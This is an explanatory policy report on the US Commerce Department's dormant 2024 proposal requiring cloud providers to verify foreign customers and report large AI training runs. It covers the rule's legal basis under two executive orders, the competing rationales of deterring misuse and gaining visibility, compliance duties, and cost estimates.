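# Know-your-customer duties for cloud providers: stopping foreign misuse or watching frontier AI training

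## The proposed rule, its two executive orders and where it stands now

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty for cloud providers legally requires companies that rent out computing power to establish who their customers are, and who controls those customers, before or while serving them. The US Commerce Department proposed such a duty on 29 January 2024. American cloud companies would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers and tell the government when a foreign person rents computing power to train a large AI model.

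Donald Trump ordered the identity checks on the last full day of his first term to counter foreign hackers. Joe Biden added the requirement to report AI training almost three years later. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own in place. Commerce has issued no final rule.

### Cloud rental, customer checks and training compute

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the part of the cloud in which customers rent computing infrastructure rather than use finished software such as webmail. The provider owns and maintains the servers, while the customer pays for processing, storage or networks and chooses the software to run on them, including the operating system. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, includes the text of the proposed rule in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The rule's definition of IaaS covers free trials as well as paid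 accounts. It includes virtual private servers, where several customers share one physical machine, and "bare-metal" servers, where one customer has the whole machine. Some foreign resellers open accounts with US providers and resell some or all of the capacity they rent, often to people the provider never deals with.

Know-your-customer (KYC) duties are most familiar from banking. A bank checks a new customer's identity against documents or databases, finds out which individuals own or control a company, and keeps records so that investigators can later trace who moved the money. When Commerce announced its proposal, its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, pointed to similar duties in other industries that address risks such as fraud, theft and the financing or other facilitation of terrorism. The proposed rule borrows banking's methods and terms. Each provider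 would keep a customer identification program (CIP), meaning written procedures for collecting, verifying and storing customers' identities. It would also have to identify a corporate customer's beneficial owners, the individuals who substantially control the company or own at least 25 percent of it.

During training, an AI model learns from data by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers. The size of a training run can be measured by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Engineers usually count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on numbers with a fractional part. For language models, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (70 ×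 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Frontier training means runs that use about as much compute as those behind the most capable models of the day.

Large models need so much computation that they are trained in data centres few companies own. A single AI chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 200 years of continuous running to complete the run just described, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips. Because the chips constantly exchange intermediate results, they work best in one building, or a few closely linked ones, with very fast connections and a great deal of electricity. Such sites cost billions of dollars. A developer that does not own one has to rent, which gives the cloud company a contract, a bill and a customer's name. A rule on cloud companies can make use of those records, but it does not reach a developer that trains on its own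 machines.

### Trump's order of 2021

On 1 April 2015, President Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. President Trump built on that declaration when he signed Executive Order 13984, which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, dates to 19 January 2021.

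The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), describes the problem behind the executive order. Foreign hackers rent American servers to steal intellectual property, spy and attack critical infrastructure. When they finish or are noticed, they drop the account and rent another. Investigators who go to the provider with a court order may find that the account belonged to a foreign reseller, which may never have recorded its own customer's identity. Without such records, it is also harder for the government to find the victims of an attack and help them defend their networks.

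Trump's order, which does not mention AI, gave the Commerce Secretary two tools. Section 1 calls for regulations that make US providers verify the identity of foreign persons who open or hold accounts, with minimum standards for documents and records. The Secretary may exempt a provider that follows good security practice, and must avoid placing an undue burden on the industry. Section 2 provides for "special measures", which are bans or conditions on accounts. The Secretary may impose them on a foreign person with a pattern of malicious use, or of selling capacity that others use maliciously, and on a whole foreign jurisdiction if a significant number of people there do either.

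The U.S. Department of Commerce took eight months to ask the public how to carry this out. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), published on 24 September 2021, was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which an agency uses to ask questions before it drafts any rules. It drew 21 comments, which is few for a measure that could affect every foreign customer of the American cloud industry.

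According to Commerce's summary in the 2024 proposal, most commenters accepted the idea of checking customers but disagreed about its scope and cost. They reported that providers had no standard list of what they asked new customers for, though they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. Some commenters wanted the broadest possible definition of a provider, to catch more attackers, while others wanted to exempt companies that sell finished software or programming platforms. A few doubted the whole idea because they expected capable attackers to evade identity checks. *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, singled out the identity checks in section 1 as "particularly problematic". Other commenters warned that special measures would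 drive foreign customers to cloud companies headquartered outside the United States.

Several of these complaints influenced the later proposal. Commerce let each provider fit its identification program to its size, products and risks. It also let providers with strong programs against abuse seek exemptions, although some commenters had argued that exemptions would defeat the point of the order. It studied the Treasury's sanctions procedures when it designed the special measures. Commenters had also objected to covering the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and the proposed definition of a "United States person" includes foreign branches but does not mention separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries.

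After two years without a proposal, the Biden administration put one on its 2023 list of tasks under the National Cybersecurity Strategy. The entry, reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, committed Commerce to publish a proposed rule under Order 13984 with requirements for providers "and resellers". The plan did not yet cover AI training.

### Biden's order of 2023 and the proposed rule

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI. In section 4.2(c), he told Commerce to propose a second duty for the same cloud companies. A provider would have to report to the department whenever a foreign person rented its capacity to train a large model that could be used for "malicious cyber-enabled activity". The report had to include at least the foreign person's identity and the existence of the training run. Commerce was to define the technical features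 that put a model in that class and update the definition as the technology changed. Until it did so, the order set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Under the same section, a US provider would have to bar foreign resellers from selling its capacity unless they reported such training runs to the provider, which would pass the reports on to Commerce. Section 4.2(d) added that providers must make sure their foreign resellers verify the identity of anyone who opens an account with the reseller.

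The phrase about malicious cyber activity is awkward in a duty that concerns AI training in general, and it was probably included for a legal reason. Biden was relying on the 2015 cyber emergency, so the reporting duty needed some connection to hacking, which the phrase provides. As a result, Commerce's rule refers to hackers throughout, even where the reports would cover developers whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

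Commerce published its proposal three months later, under a title that mentions only the cyber emergency. The proposed rule has three parts. First, every US provider would have to verify its foreign customers through a customer identification program and make sure that its foreign resellers did the same. Second, the Secretary could, after an investigation, prohibit or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person or for persons in a particular foreign jurisdiction. Third, a provider would have to report each covered transaction it knows of. A covered transaction is a deal by or for a foreign person that results, or could result, in the training of a model that meets the rule's trigger.

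The public had until 29 April 2024 to comment. That day the law firm Akin Gump, in *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), described the package as "significant" new duties to know, monitor and report on customers. A proposed rule is not binding, and Commerce never issued a final one.

### The rule in December 2026

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. His own 2021 order, Order 13984, stayed in force. The best evidence is a notice he signed on 24 March 2026, printed in the Federal Register (2026). A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it, and the notice continued the one declared in 2015. It lists both orders among the steps taken to deal with the emergency, but describes only Order 14110 as revoked. The extension runs to 1 April 2027, according to PRIA's *Continuation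 of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), a summary from a policy-tracking service.

The status of the rulemaking itself is harder to establish. The usual place to track a rule like this one (RIN 0694-AJ35) is the Unified Agenda, the federal government's periodic list of rules its agencies are working on. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024), published three weeks before Trump took office, still listed the rule among the bureau's projects. The rule is missing from the highlights of the spring 2025 agenda in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). Those highlights include an item on cloud computing products and services, but it belongs to a separate programme on technology from foreign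 adversaries. They also include a rule on reports from developers of advanced AI models, which began under Biden's revoked order and was still listed months after the revocation, so an entry in the agenda is weak evidence that a rule is still active.

The most recent agenda came out on 3 July 2026. It appears to be the only edition for 2026 and has 3,954 entries, including 808 "long-term" actions on which agencies expect to publish nothing within a year, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026). The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reviewed Commerce's entries in *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*. The cloud rule is not among the actions the firm lists as due within a year, long-term, completed or withdrawn. It is also absent from the withdrawn rules that the firm picked out of the previous agenda in *Exports,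 Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*. The firm selects what matters to traders, so these omissions do not settle whether Commerce has formally withdrawn the rule or merely left it inactive.

The evidence is firmer that nothing is about to happen, and the proposal is best described as dormant. Agencies normally send significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs for review before publishing them. The government's online register of pending reviews, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, listed 187 entries in early December 2026, the newest dated 4 December, and did not include this rule (RIN 0694-AJ35).

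### Two halves on different legal footing

The whole proposal is dormant, but the revocation affects only the parts that relied on the revoked order. The emergency powers belong to the president, and Commerce can use them only as far as a president has delegated them by order, so each part of the proposal depends on the order behind it.

| Part of the proposed rule | Order behind it | Standing of that order |
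|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on foreign customers | 13984, section 1 | In force |
| Special measures | 13984, section 2 | In force |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers | 14110, section 4.2(d); arguably also 13984, section 1 | 14110 revoked, 13984 in force |
| Reports on AI training | 14110, section 4.2(c) | Revoked |

Commerce could still finish the rules on identity checks and special measures without a new decision by the president, because Trump's 2021 instruction to propose them remains in force. That instruction relies on a national emergency, which stays in effect as long as he or a successor renews it each spring.

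It is unclear whether Commerce could keep the requirement for resellers. The explicit demand that they verify their customers came from Biden's Order 14110. But Trump's Order 13984 had already called for procedures to identify any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee" of American cloud products, and a reseller's customer fits the term "sub-lessee" well. Officials seem to have read it that way before Order 14110 existed, since the 2023 cybersecurity task list included resellers in a rule based on Order 13984 alone. Commerce would therefore have a reasonable argument for keeping the requirement.

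Commerce would have a much weaker legal basis for requiring the training reports. Order 13984 deals with who customers are, what records providers keep and when the government may shut an account. It gives Commerce no evident authority to demand a report on what a customer is computing. The department could point out that the proposed reports concern models useful for hacking, which is the subject of the national emergency underlying the order, but it would be stretching an order that predates the idea of such reports. The emergency that Biden relied on is still in effect, so a president could quickly restore the reporting duty with a new order, without a vote in Congress. Trump has not signed one, and when his administration turned to foreign customers' use of advanced chips in data centres in November 2026, it used export controls instead.

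## Settling the purpose: two arguments for knowing who rents computing power

The two halves of the proposed rule rest on different executive orders, and people support them for different reasons. One reason is misuse deterrence, since verifying customers makes it harder and riskier for malicious actors to use rented computing power. The other is visibility, since cloud companies can tell the government who is training the largest AI models, when and where, regardless of the developer's intentions. Both reasons support a duty called "know your customer", but they depend on different facts, and a rule that serves one purpose well may do little for the other.

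### Misuse deterrence

The older argument concerns hackers. Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser, issued a short statement on the day of the 2021 order. O'Brien (2021) described it as closing a "security loophole" in American cloud products and reducing malign actors' access to them. The opening paragraphs of Order 13984 supply the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Foreign attackers rent American servers without proving who they are, and move on before officials can trace them.
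2. If providers verify identities and keep records, investigators can trace an account to a person or company.
3. Providers can then refuse that customer, and the government can order them to.
4. Attackers face higher costs and more risk of exposure, so fewer attacks come from American servers.

The argument depends on its second step, which assumes that the identity a provider verifies belongs to the person who will use the server. An attacker who signs up with a stolen passport or a front company, or who breaks into an honest customer's account, leaves records that point to someone else. These records may still help investigators connect several accounts if the attacker reuses a payment card or an address. They are less useful against more careful attackers, and the most careful are often the most dangerous.

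Tracing a customer helps after an attack, but the name is most useful when someone can act on it, and a hacker who works for a foreign government has little to fear from an American warrant. Refusing a customer can prevent an attack, but only if the provider recognises the customer.

Even if every step of the argument holds, fewer attacks from American servers need not mean fewer attacks overall, because an attacker whom American providers turn away can rent in another country, where an American court order is harder to enforce. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in its proposal that it could not calculate with certainty how many attacks target the industry, and that it lacked the data to put a precise monetary value on the rule's benefits.

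The argument also requires very broad coverage, because many attacks need little computing power. One small virtual server can be enough to send commands to malicious software on other people's machines. The bureau considered exempting small companies but decided against it, reasoning that unregulated access through even one of them could let malicious actors attack the entire network.

### Visibility

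The newer argument applies equally to developers whom nobody suspects of a crime. Governments often have to rely on AI companies for information about frontier training. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, warned that such self-reporting may not always be reliable, because companies have growing incentives to obscure their results. The cloud provider is a second source of information, and the case for using it goes like this:

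1. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, tend to appear first in models that use a great deal of training compute.
2. Few companies own enough hardware for such training, and many developers rent from them.
3. A provider knows how much computing power each customer uses, because it has to send a bill.
4. The provider can therefore tell the government when a customer has enough for frontier training, without relying on the developer.
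5. The government can then question the developer, ask for tests or intervene before the model does harm.

The scale of the training makes the middle steps plausible. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the interim threshold in Biden's order. That estimate looks high, because at the chip's rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and the 34 percent utilisation they assume, about 38,000 chips would be enough. On either figure, very few customers of any provider could train such a model, and the provider would know all of them.

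The argument for watching frontier AI training depends on one provider, independent of the developer, seeing most of the training run. Changes in how and where developers train could therefore undermine it more than they would the argument for deterring misuse. Stolen passports are less of a problem for it, because the provider does not have to establish anyone's motives and the customer may have no reason to give a false name.

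### Egan and Heim's scheme

The main statement of the visibility case is *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), published in October 2023, the month Biden signed Order 14110. It proposed that the US government require providers to identify only those customers who use very large amounts of compute. Janet Egan was at the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

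Their threshold would start at about the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. Only a handful of models had reached that level. They cited an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million, and argued that a company able to spend that much could also afford an identity check. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it if developers could reach the same capabilities with less compute, or raise it if defences against AI's harms improved.

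Above the threshold, a provider would collect a company's proof of incorporation, a list of its directors and board members, and the names, birth dates and nationalities of its beneficial owners. It would check these against government registries and ask in general terms what the computing power was for. It would also watch for changes in usage, such as a pattern that suggested a different purpose from the one the customer had described.

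Nobody can know a customer's total in advance, so Egan and Heim suggested warnings when the customer reached, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. They expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or clearly enough to qualify. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, which gives the provider time to make inquiries. A customer's total overstates the size of its final training run because developers also run experiments. Egan and Heim put total use at perhaps two to four times the compute of the training itself.

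They gave several reasons for the scheme. It could warn the government of potentially problematic or sudden advances in AI capability. The government could also see which companies were working at the frontier and talk to them about risk. Running the scheme would build expertise in a new unit at the Commerce Department, and officials would need that expertise to write any later rules on AI. The unit could also check whether leading AI companies were keeping the voluntary safety commitments they had made to the White House that year.

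Another reason was closer to access denial, which means keeping computing power from a rival state's companies. Chinese companies could legally rent chips that export controls stopped them from buying. Egan and Heim wanted to require a licence before any company on the Entity List, a US government trade blacklist, could rent above the threshold.

The proposed reporting rule only partly serves the purpose of early warning. Providers would keep records on every customer above the threshold but report only those that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible factors included being on a sanctions list, strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more compute than developers typically used for the most advanced models. The last factor could give early warning. But an American developer with known investors, training a model about as large as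 its rivals', would match none of the factors. Its provider would have nothing to report unless the government widened the profile or asked for the records.

Egan and Heim acknowledged that a high threshold would miss smaller models, developed without massive amounts of compute, that already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons or helped with targeted cyberattacks. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch them would, they argued, burden the industry and give officials more information than they could handle. They left those risks to other safeguards, including intelligence work on known actors and cooperation between government and industry against hacking. The main proposal for visibility therefore leaves unaddressed most of the misuse that deterrence is meant to prevent. Egan and Heim noted that Trump's order covered customers below the threshold, and suggested combining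 light checks for everyone with thorough ones above it.

Egan and Heim also drew a warning from banking. American banks faced reporting duties from 1972, but regulators did not enforce them until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports and to more evasion. Customers split large sums into deposits below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim expected some AI developers to try the same with compute.

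### Where the visibility argument could fail

Splitting a training run between providers was difficult in 2023 but has since become easier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how a developer could divide a run into parallel jobs at several cloud companies, each too small to attract attention. Newer training methods let separate groups of chips work independently for long periods. The model INTELLECT-1, for example, was trained over the internet by groups of chips that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. According to the paper, such methods make this kind of evasion significantly more feasible, though it is uncertain how likely anyone is to try it.

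*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer refused by one provider may also split its work across other companies or countries. Providers could catch some of this by comparing records, but Egan and Heim noted that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other. The premise that one provider sees the whole training run therefore still holds for developers who have no reason to hide, but for those who do, it is weaker than when Egan and Heim wrote.

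The argument also assumed that providers were independent of developers, which was doubtful from the start. Google trains models in its own data centres. When Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic had close partnerships with the cloud companies that served them. A provider that owns the developer, or depends on its success, is hardly independent. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted the duty to cover computing power that a company supplies to itself, so that a developer could not escape it by classing its use as internal. Egan and Heim thought that covering in-house computing power would probably require new legal authority.

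Training compute has also become a less reliable indicator of danger. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes improvements that come after training, such as letting a finished model use much more computing power on each problem. A training threshold does not capture these gains. Providers could look for unusual amounts of such use, but according to the paper, a hacker searching code for weaknesses probably would not stand out from ordinary customers. Reports on frontier training can still alert the government that a powerful new model is coming, but they provide much less information about what people will be able to do with existing models.

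### The purpose stated in the proposed rule

Section 7.300 of the proposed rule, headed "Purpose and scope", begins by saying that foreign actors may use American cloud products for malicious cyber activity. It then lists three purposes "in light of these threats". The first is to require providers and their foreign resellers to verify and record the identity of foreign customers, to help with law-enforcement requests and otherwise implement the two executive orders. The other two are to prevent foreigners from using American cloud products for malicious cyber activity and to safeguard national security. The section does not mention early warning of AI training, and its only link to training is the reference to Biden's order.

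This language is about deterring misuse, and officials used it elsewhere too. Alan Estevez, who led the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) that the proposal put "foreign malicious cyber actors on notice". When the bureau described the rule's benefits, it discussed stolen data, disrupted services and the difficulty of tracing attackers, but assigned no benefit to knowing about a training run.

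The bureau justified the training reports by arguing that malicious foreign actors could use American computing power to train large models that assist or automate their attacks. On that reasoning, the reports would help deter misuse. But a hacker who wants help from AI can use or adapt an existing model for a tiny fraction of the cost of training one with 10²⁶ operations. The argument makes more sense for a government with a large hacking programme, though such a government could also train the model in its own country or act through a respectable-looking company.

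Other provisions better fit the aim of visibility into AI training. The duty to report depends on what the customer trains and requires no sign of bad intent. Section 7.305, on compliance, lists use by "foreign malicious cyber actors" separately from use by a foreign person to train a large model, and allows the department to recommend measures against either risk. A provider exempt from the identity checks would still have to report training. The press release also mentions the national security risks of frontier models alongside the abuse of cloud services by malicious actors.

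Biden's order helps to explain this mixture of purposes. Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), required much fuller reporting from developers themselves. Under the Defense Production Act, companies had to tell the government about current and planned training of powerful models, their security measures and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. The cloud reports used the same general threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and look like a way to get information about foreign developers, whom the government could not so easily order to report.

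The cloud reporting rules were also narrower than those for developers. Developers had to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data starting at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. The interim test for cloud reports had no such lower threshold. That omission makes sense if the cloud reports concern hacking, but very little sense if they are meant to warn of dangerous training in general.

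Section 7.300 therefore describes the identity checks accurately but the training reports poorly. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, complained that the rule's aims were unclear, and later writers have made them less clear. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to halt AI training worldwide, cites the Commerce rule as a sign that the government intends to apply customer checks to AI training infrastructure, but the only order it names is Order 13984, which is about hackers.

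### What each purpose predicts

A rule's stated purpose settles practical choices. The table shows what a rule would look like if it were written for only one of the two purposes.

| Design choice | Misuse deterrence | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies to cover | Every provider and reseller, because attackers will go to whichever one does not check | The few able to host frontier training, including those that train their own models |
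| Size of customer | Any, down to a single server or a free trial | Only customers near or above a high compute threshold |
| Foreign customers or all | Mainly foreign ones, with enough checking to catch those who pose as Americans | All, because a model's risks do not depend on the developer's nationality |
| When to report | When investigators ask, or when the provider sees signs of an attack | Before the run or early in it, with updates if plans change |
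| What to report | Identity, payment details, internet addresses and links to other accounts | The developer's identity, the compute used and planned, and the place, dates and purpose of the run |
| Response | Investigate, close the account and refuse the customer | Contact the developer, ask about safety tests and restrict access only if there is a reason |

The two arguments differ most over nationality. Deterring misuse gives some reason to focus on foreign customers, since American police can more easily question or arrest a suspect at home. If the aim is to watch frontier AI training, a rule limited to foreigners misses some of the most important developers. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the cloud duty to domestic customers at frontier scale so that the government could identify risks arising at home. American developers had a separate duty to file their own reports under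 Biden's order, but that order has been revoked.

The two purposes also differ in when the information is needed. A record of a hacker's identity can be useful months after an attack, but a warning about a training run loses most of its value once the developer has finished training and released the model. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers report each customer's total compute to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to accredited auditors twice a year. Providers would multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the seconds of use, then check the total against billing records. These reports could work well for showing afterwards whether a customer had exceeded a limit, but a 90-day training run could begin and end between two of them.

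## Identifying the customer: what providers must collect and whether it stops attackers

The argument that identity checks would deter misuse depends on providers being able to find out who will really use a server. The proposed rule would require every American provider to try. State hackers have rented American servers under false names before, and they have other ways of getting the same computing power, so the checks would probably deter careless criminals more than the attackers who most worry the government.

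### Separating foreign customers from American ones

The duty to verify identities applies only to foreign customers and owners, so a provider would start by working out which customers are foreign. The rule defines a "United States person" as a citizen, a permanent resident, an entity organised under American law or anyone located in the United States. If the customer and all its beneficial owners qualify, the provider does not have to verify their identities. If a foreigner living abroad owns 30 percent of a Delaware company, the provider would have to verify that owner's identity.

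A provider would have to use "reasonable due diligence" to verify a customer's claim to be American. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, cloud providers and domain registries, argued that this means identifying everybody, since a provider can be confident that a customer is not foreign only after checking. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, the think tank's response to the 2024 proposal, likewise argued that if Americans were not checked, foreigners could avoid the checks by claiming to be American. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation supports this reading because it describes collecting basic data from all prospective customers, although the regulation itself lists the data only for foreign ones.

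The coalition also objected that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, while a provider that screens every customer would collect data on purely American dealings too. Commerce could answer that providers can't identify foreign customers without asking everyone. No court has had to decide the question, because the rule never became final.

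Sorting customers by nationality may be the weakest part of the procedure. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel drawn largely from technology and telecommunications companies, studied the abuse of American servers at the White House's request. In *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), NSTAC concluded that no technical method can quickly and accurately separate foreign from domestic abusers in routine online sales. Foreign attackers often pose as Americans already, and the committee expected that extra requirements for foreigners would give them more reason to do so.

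### From sign-up to yearly certification

Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to collect:

- the customer's full legal name, or every name under which a business has operated;
- a street address, the places from which the customer will use the service and, for a company, its legal home and the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet;
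- an email address and a telephone number;
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which the customer uses or manages the account, with the date and time of each visit.

The last item would grow for as long as the account existed, and it could help a provider notice when a stranger had taken over the account. The bureau left out national identification numbers, which Trump's order had included among the records to keep. It decided that checking them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary for verifying identity.

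The provider would then verify the customer's identity, using documents, other methods or both. The regulation requires the provider to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, but lets it choose the methods and decide which documents to accept. The bureau said this flexibility would keep costs down. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition considered it risky for providers, because they could not know in advance whether their methods would satisfy the government. A violation could bring a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a wilful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison. The coalition expected cautious companies to demand documents from everyone.

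Companies would be harder to check than individuals. The provider would have to check each beneficial owner in the same way as the person opening the account, require the customer to report new owners, and periodically confirm that the information was still correct. According to the coalition, providers rarely ask about owners now, and much of the information is not public. The Treasury had planned to make most American companies report their owners to a federal register from January 2024, but in March 2025 it exempted companies formed in the United States. A cloud provider checking an American shell company would therefore depend heavily on what the company chose to disclose.

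Each program would also need a procedure for customers who fail the checks, covering when the provider refuses or closes an account and how a legitimate customer can appeal. The procedure could let a customer use an account with restricted permissions or closer monitoring while the checks continue. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement to verify identity before opening the account, and the bureau asked for comments on whether to allow it. Early access could be enough for an attacker, who may need a server for only a few hours.

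The provider would keep its records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. The records would include the identifying data, a copy or description of any documents, the results of other checks and an explanation of how the provider resolved any discrepancy. Only employees who needed the records could see them, and the provider would have to protect them with encryption or similar methods. Investigators would ask for a customer's file when they had a case, and the government would not receive files automatically.

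Foreign resellers would have to run their own equivalent programs. If Commerce asked for a reseller's written program, the American provider would have ten days to produce it. A provider that received evidence of a reseller's failings would have to take steps to close the reseller's account, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed them. American resellers would count as providers, though they could adopt the program of the company whose capacity they resell.

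These duties address the problem of unidentified customers who buy through foreign resellers. People who briefed NSTAC also warned that one stolen administrator password at a reseller could expose the accounts of dozens of customers. Even under the rule, the reseller would hold the identity records abroad, where American investigators have less power to demand them.

Every provider would certify its program to Commerce each year and submit a certification for each foreign reseller. The provider would describe how it verifies customers and detects attacks, and state how often it had failed to establish an identity. For each foreign customer it had still not verified, it would give the dates when the customer received service and when it planned to cut the customer off. New providers would have to file before serving any foreign customer. Commerce could use these filings to find companies that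 were neglecting their checks, but not to detect false identities that had passed them.

### Special measures and the exemption

Section 7.307 sets out how the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a customer or a whole jurisdiction. The Secretary could open an investigation independently or after a referral from another agency or a cloud provider. The Secretary would consult the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, and would weigh the harm to legitimate business and to American providers' ability to compete. For a jurisdiction, the Secretary would also consider how well it helps American investigators. A measure would expire after 365 days unless the Secretary renewed it.

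This process is far too slow to stop an attack in progress. According to the bureau's explanation, a measure would take effect 30 days after publication, while under the regulation no provider would have to act within the first 180 days. Attackers can set up new servers within minutes or hours, according to NSTAC. Special measures make more sense against a reseller that repeatedly serves hackers, since it has a business to lose and can less easily start again under another name.

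Under Section 7.306, the Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider from the identity checks if it runs an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". The program would look for warning signs of an attack, respond to them and adapt as attackers changed their methods. Warning signs could include suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity or a complaint from a victim. The provider's board or senior management would oversee the program. Commerce would also consider whether the provider helps law enforcement and shares threat data with other companies through a consortium. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes this consortium approach as an alternative to the know-your-customer requirement.

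The exemption is sensible because an attacker's behaviour may expose an account that passed an identity check with a stolen passport. Many providers already use methods to detect or limit abuse. NSTAC heard that some reject customers whose postal address, telephone number and IP address do not match, limit how much computing power new customers can use, or use machine learning to estimate how trustworthy an account is. Exempt providers would still have to report AI training.

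Critics doubted that companies would use the exemption. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought an acceptable program could cost more than the checks it replaced, and noted that a provider would struggle to look for suspicious identity documents without collecting them. The Secretary could also revoke an exemption at any time. ITIF wanted to reverse the arrangement by giving companies with good security a clear and lasting exemption and placing extra duties on those that do too little. Its proposal would focus the burden better, provided Commerce could tell which companies had good security. But it would also let attackers open accounts anonymously with any provider whose defences appeared good in its documentation.

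### What the checks would cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how many firms the rule would cover. The low estimate is based on about 25 providers that sell directly to customers. The high estimate adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, for a total of 1,837 firms, although the bureau acknowledged that most of the resellers probably do not resell cloud services.

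The bureau allowed 20 minutes of a manager's time, or about $39, to check and record each new customer. It assumed each firm would check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year. At the upper end, these checks would cost $71.5 million (1,837 firms × 1,000 accounts × $38.94). Keeping the programs up to date adds $72.8 million, and the remaining tasks account for the rest of the total.

The high estimate probably includes too many resellers, but it also assumes far too few accounts at the largest companies. A provider that opened a million foreign accounts a year would spend about $39 million on its own, even at the bureau's rate. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought almost all of the bureau's inputs were wrong.

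| Item | Bureau of Industry and Security | Internet Infrastructure Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | 25 to 1,837 | Potentially more than 17,000 |
| New accounts to check | 100 to 1,000 per firm each year | Many times more, if the rule covers web hosting |
| Time per check | 20 minutes | 31 to 210 days, from a survey of banks |
| Cost per check | About $39 | $500 to $4,500, from the same survey |
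| Setting up a program | About two weeks of a manager's time | At least a year of engineering and over $1 million for a smaller company |

The disagreement over the number of firms comes from the definition of IaaS, which requires that customers be able to run software "that is not predefined". The bureau said this covers content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their readers, and proxy services, which relay a user's internet traffic. The coalition objected that customers of these services generally cannot run their own software. It feared that a broad reading would also cover blogging platforms and online storage for family photographs.

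The coalition's figures for the cost of each check call for caution because they come from Fenergo, a company that sells compliance software to banks. A review could plausibly take months for a corporation with several layers of owners, but not for a student renting one small server. Automated services can compare an individual's passport with a photograph in minutes. The cost is therefore probably closer to the bureau's figure for most individuals and closer to the coalition's for complicated companies. The bureau had no monetary estimate of the benefits, so its analysis cannot show whether even the low total would be worth paying.

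### How attackers get American servers

Foreign state hackers rent American servers. Microsoft reported in March 2021 that Hafnium, a Chinese state-backed group that had broken into its Exchange email software, operated mainly from virtual private servers leased in the United States. In July 2018, American prosecutors charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers with hacking Democratic Party organisations during the 2016 election. According to the indictment, the officers leased a server in Arizona to receive data from the victims' computers. They bought servers and web addresses with bitcoin, used hundreds of email accounts and gave false names and addresses, including an address in New York.

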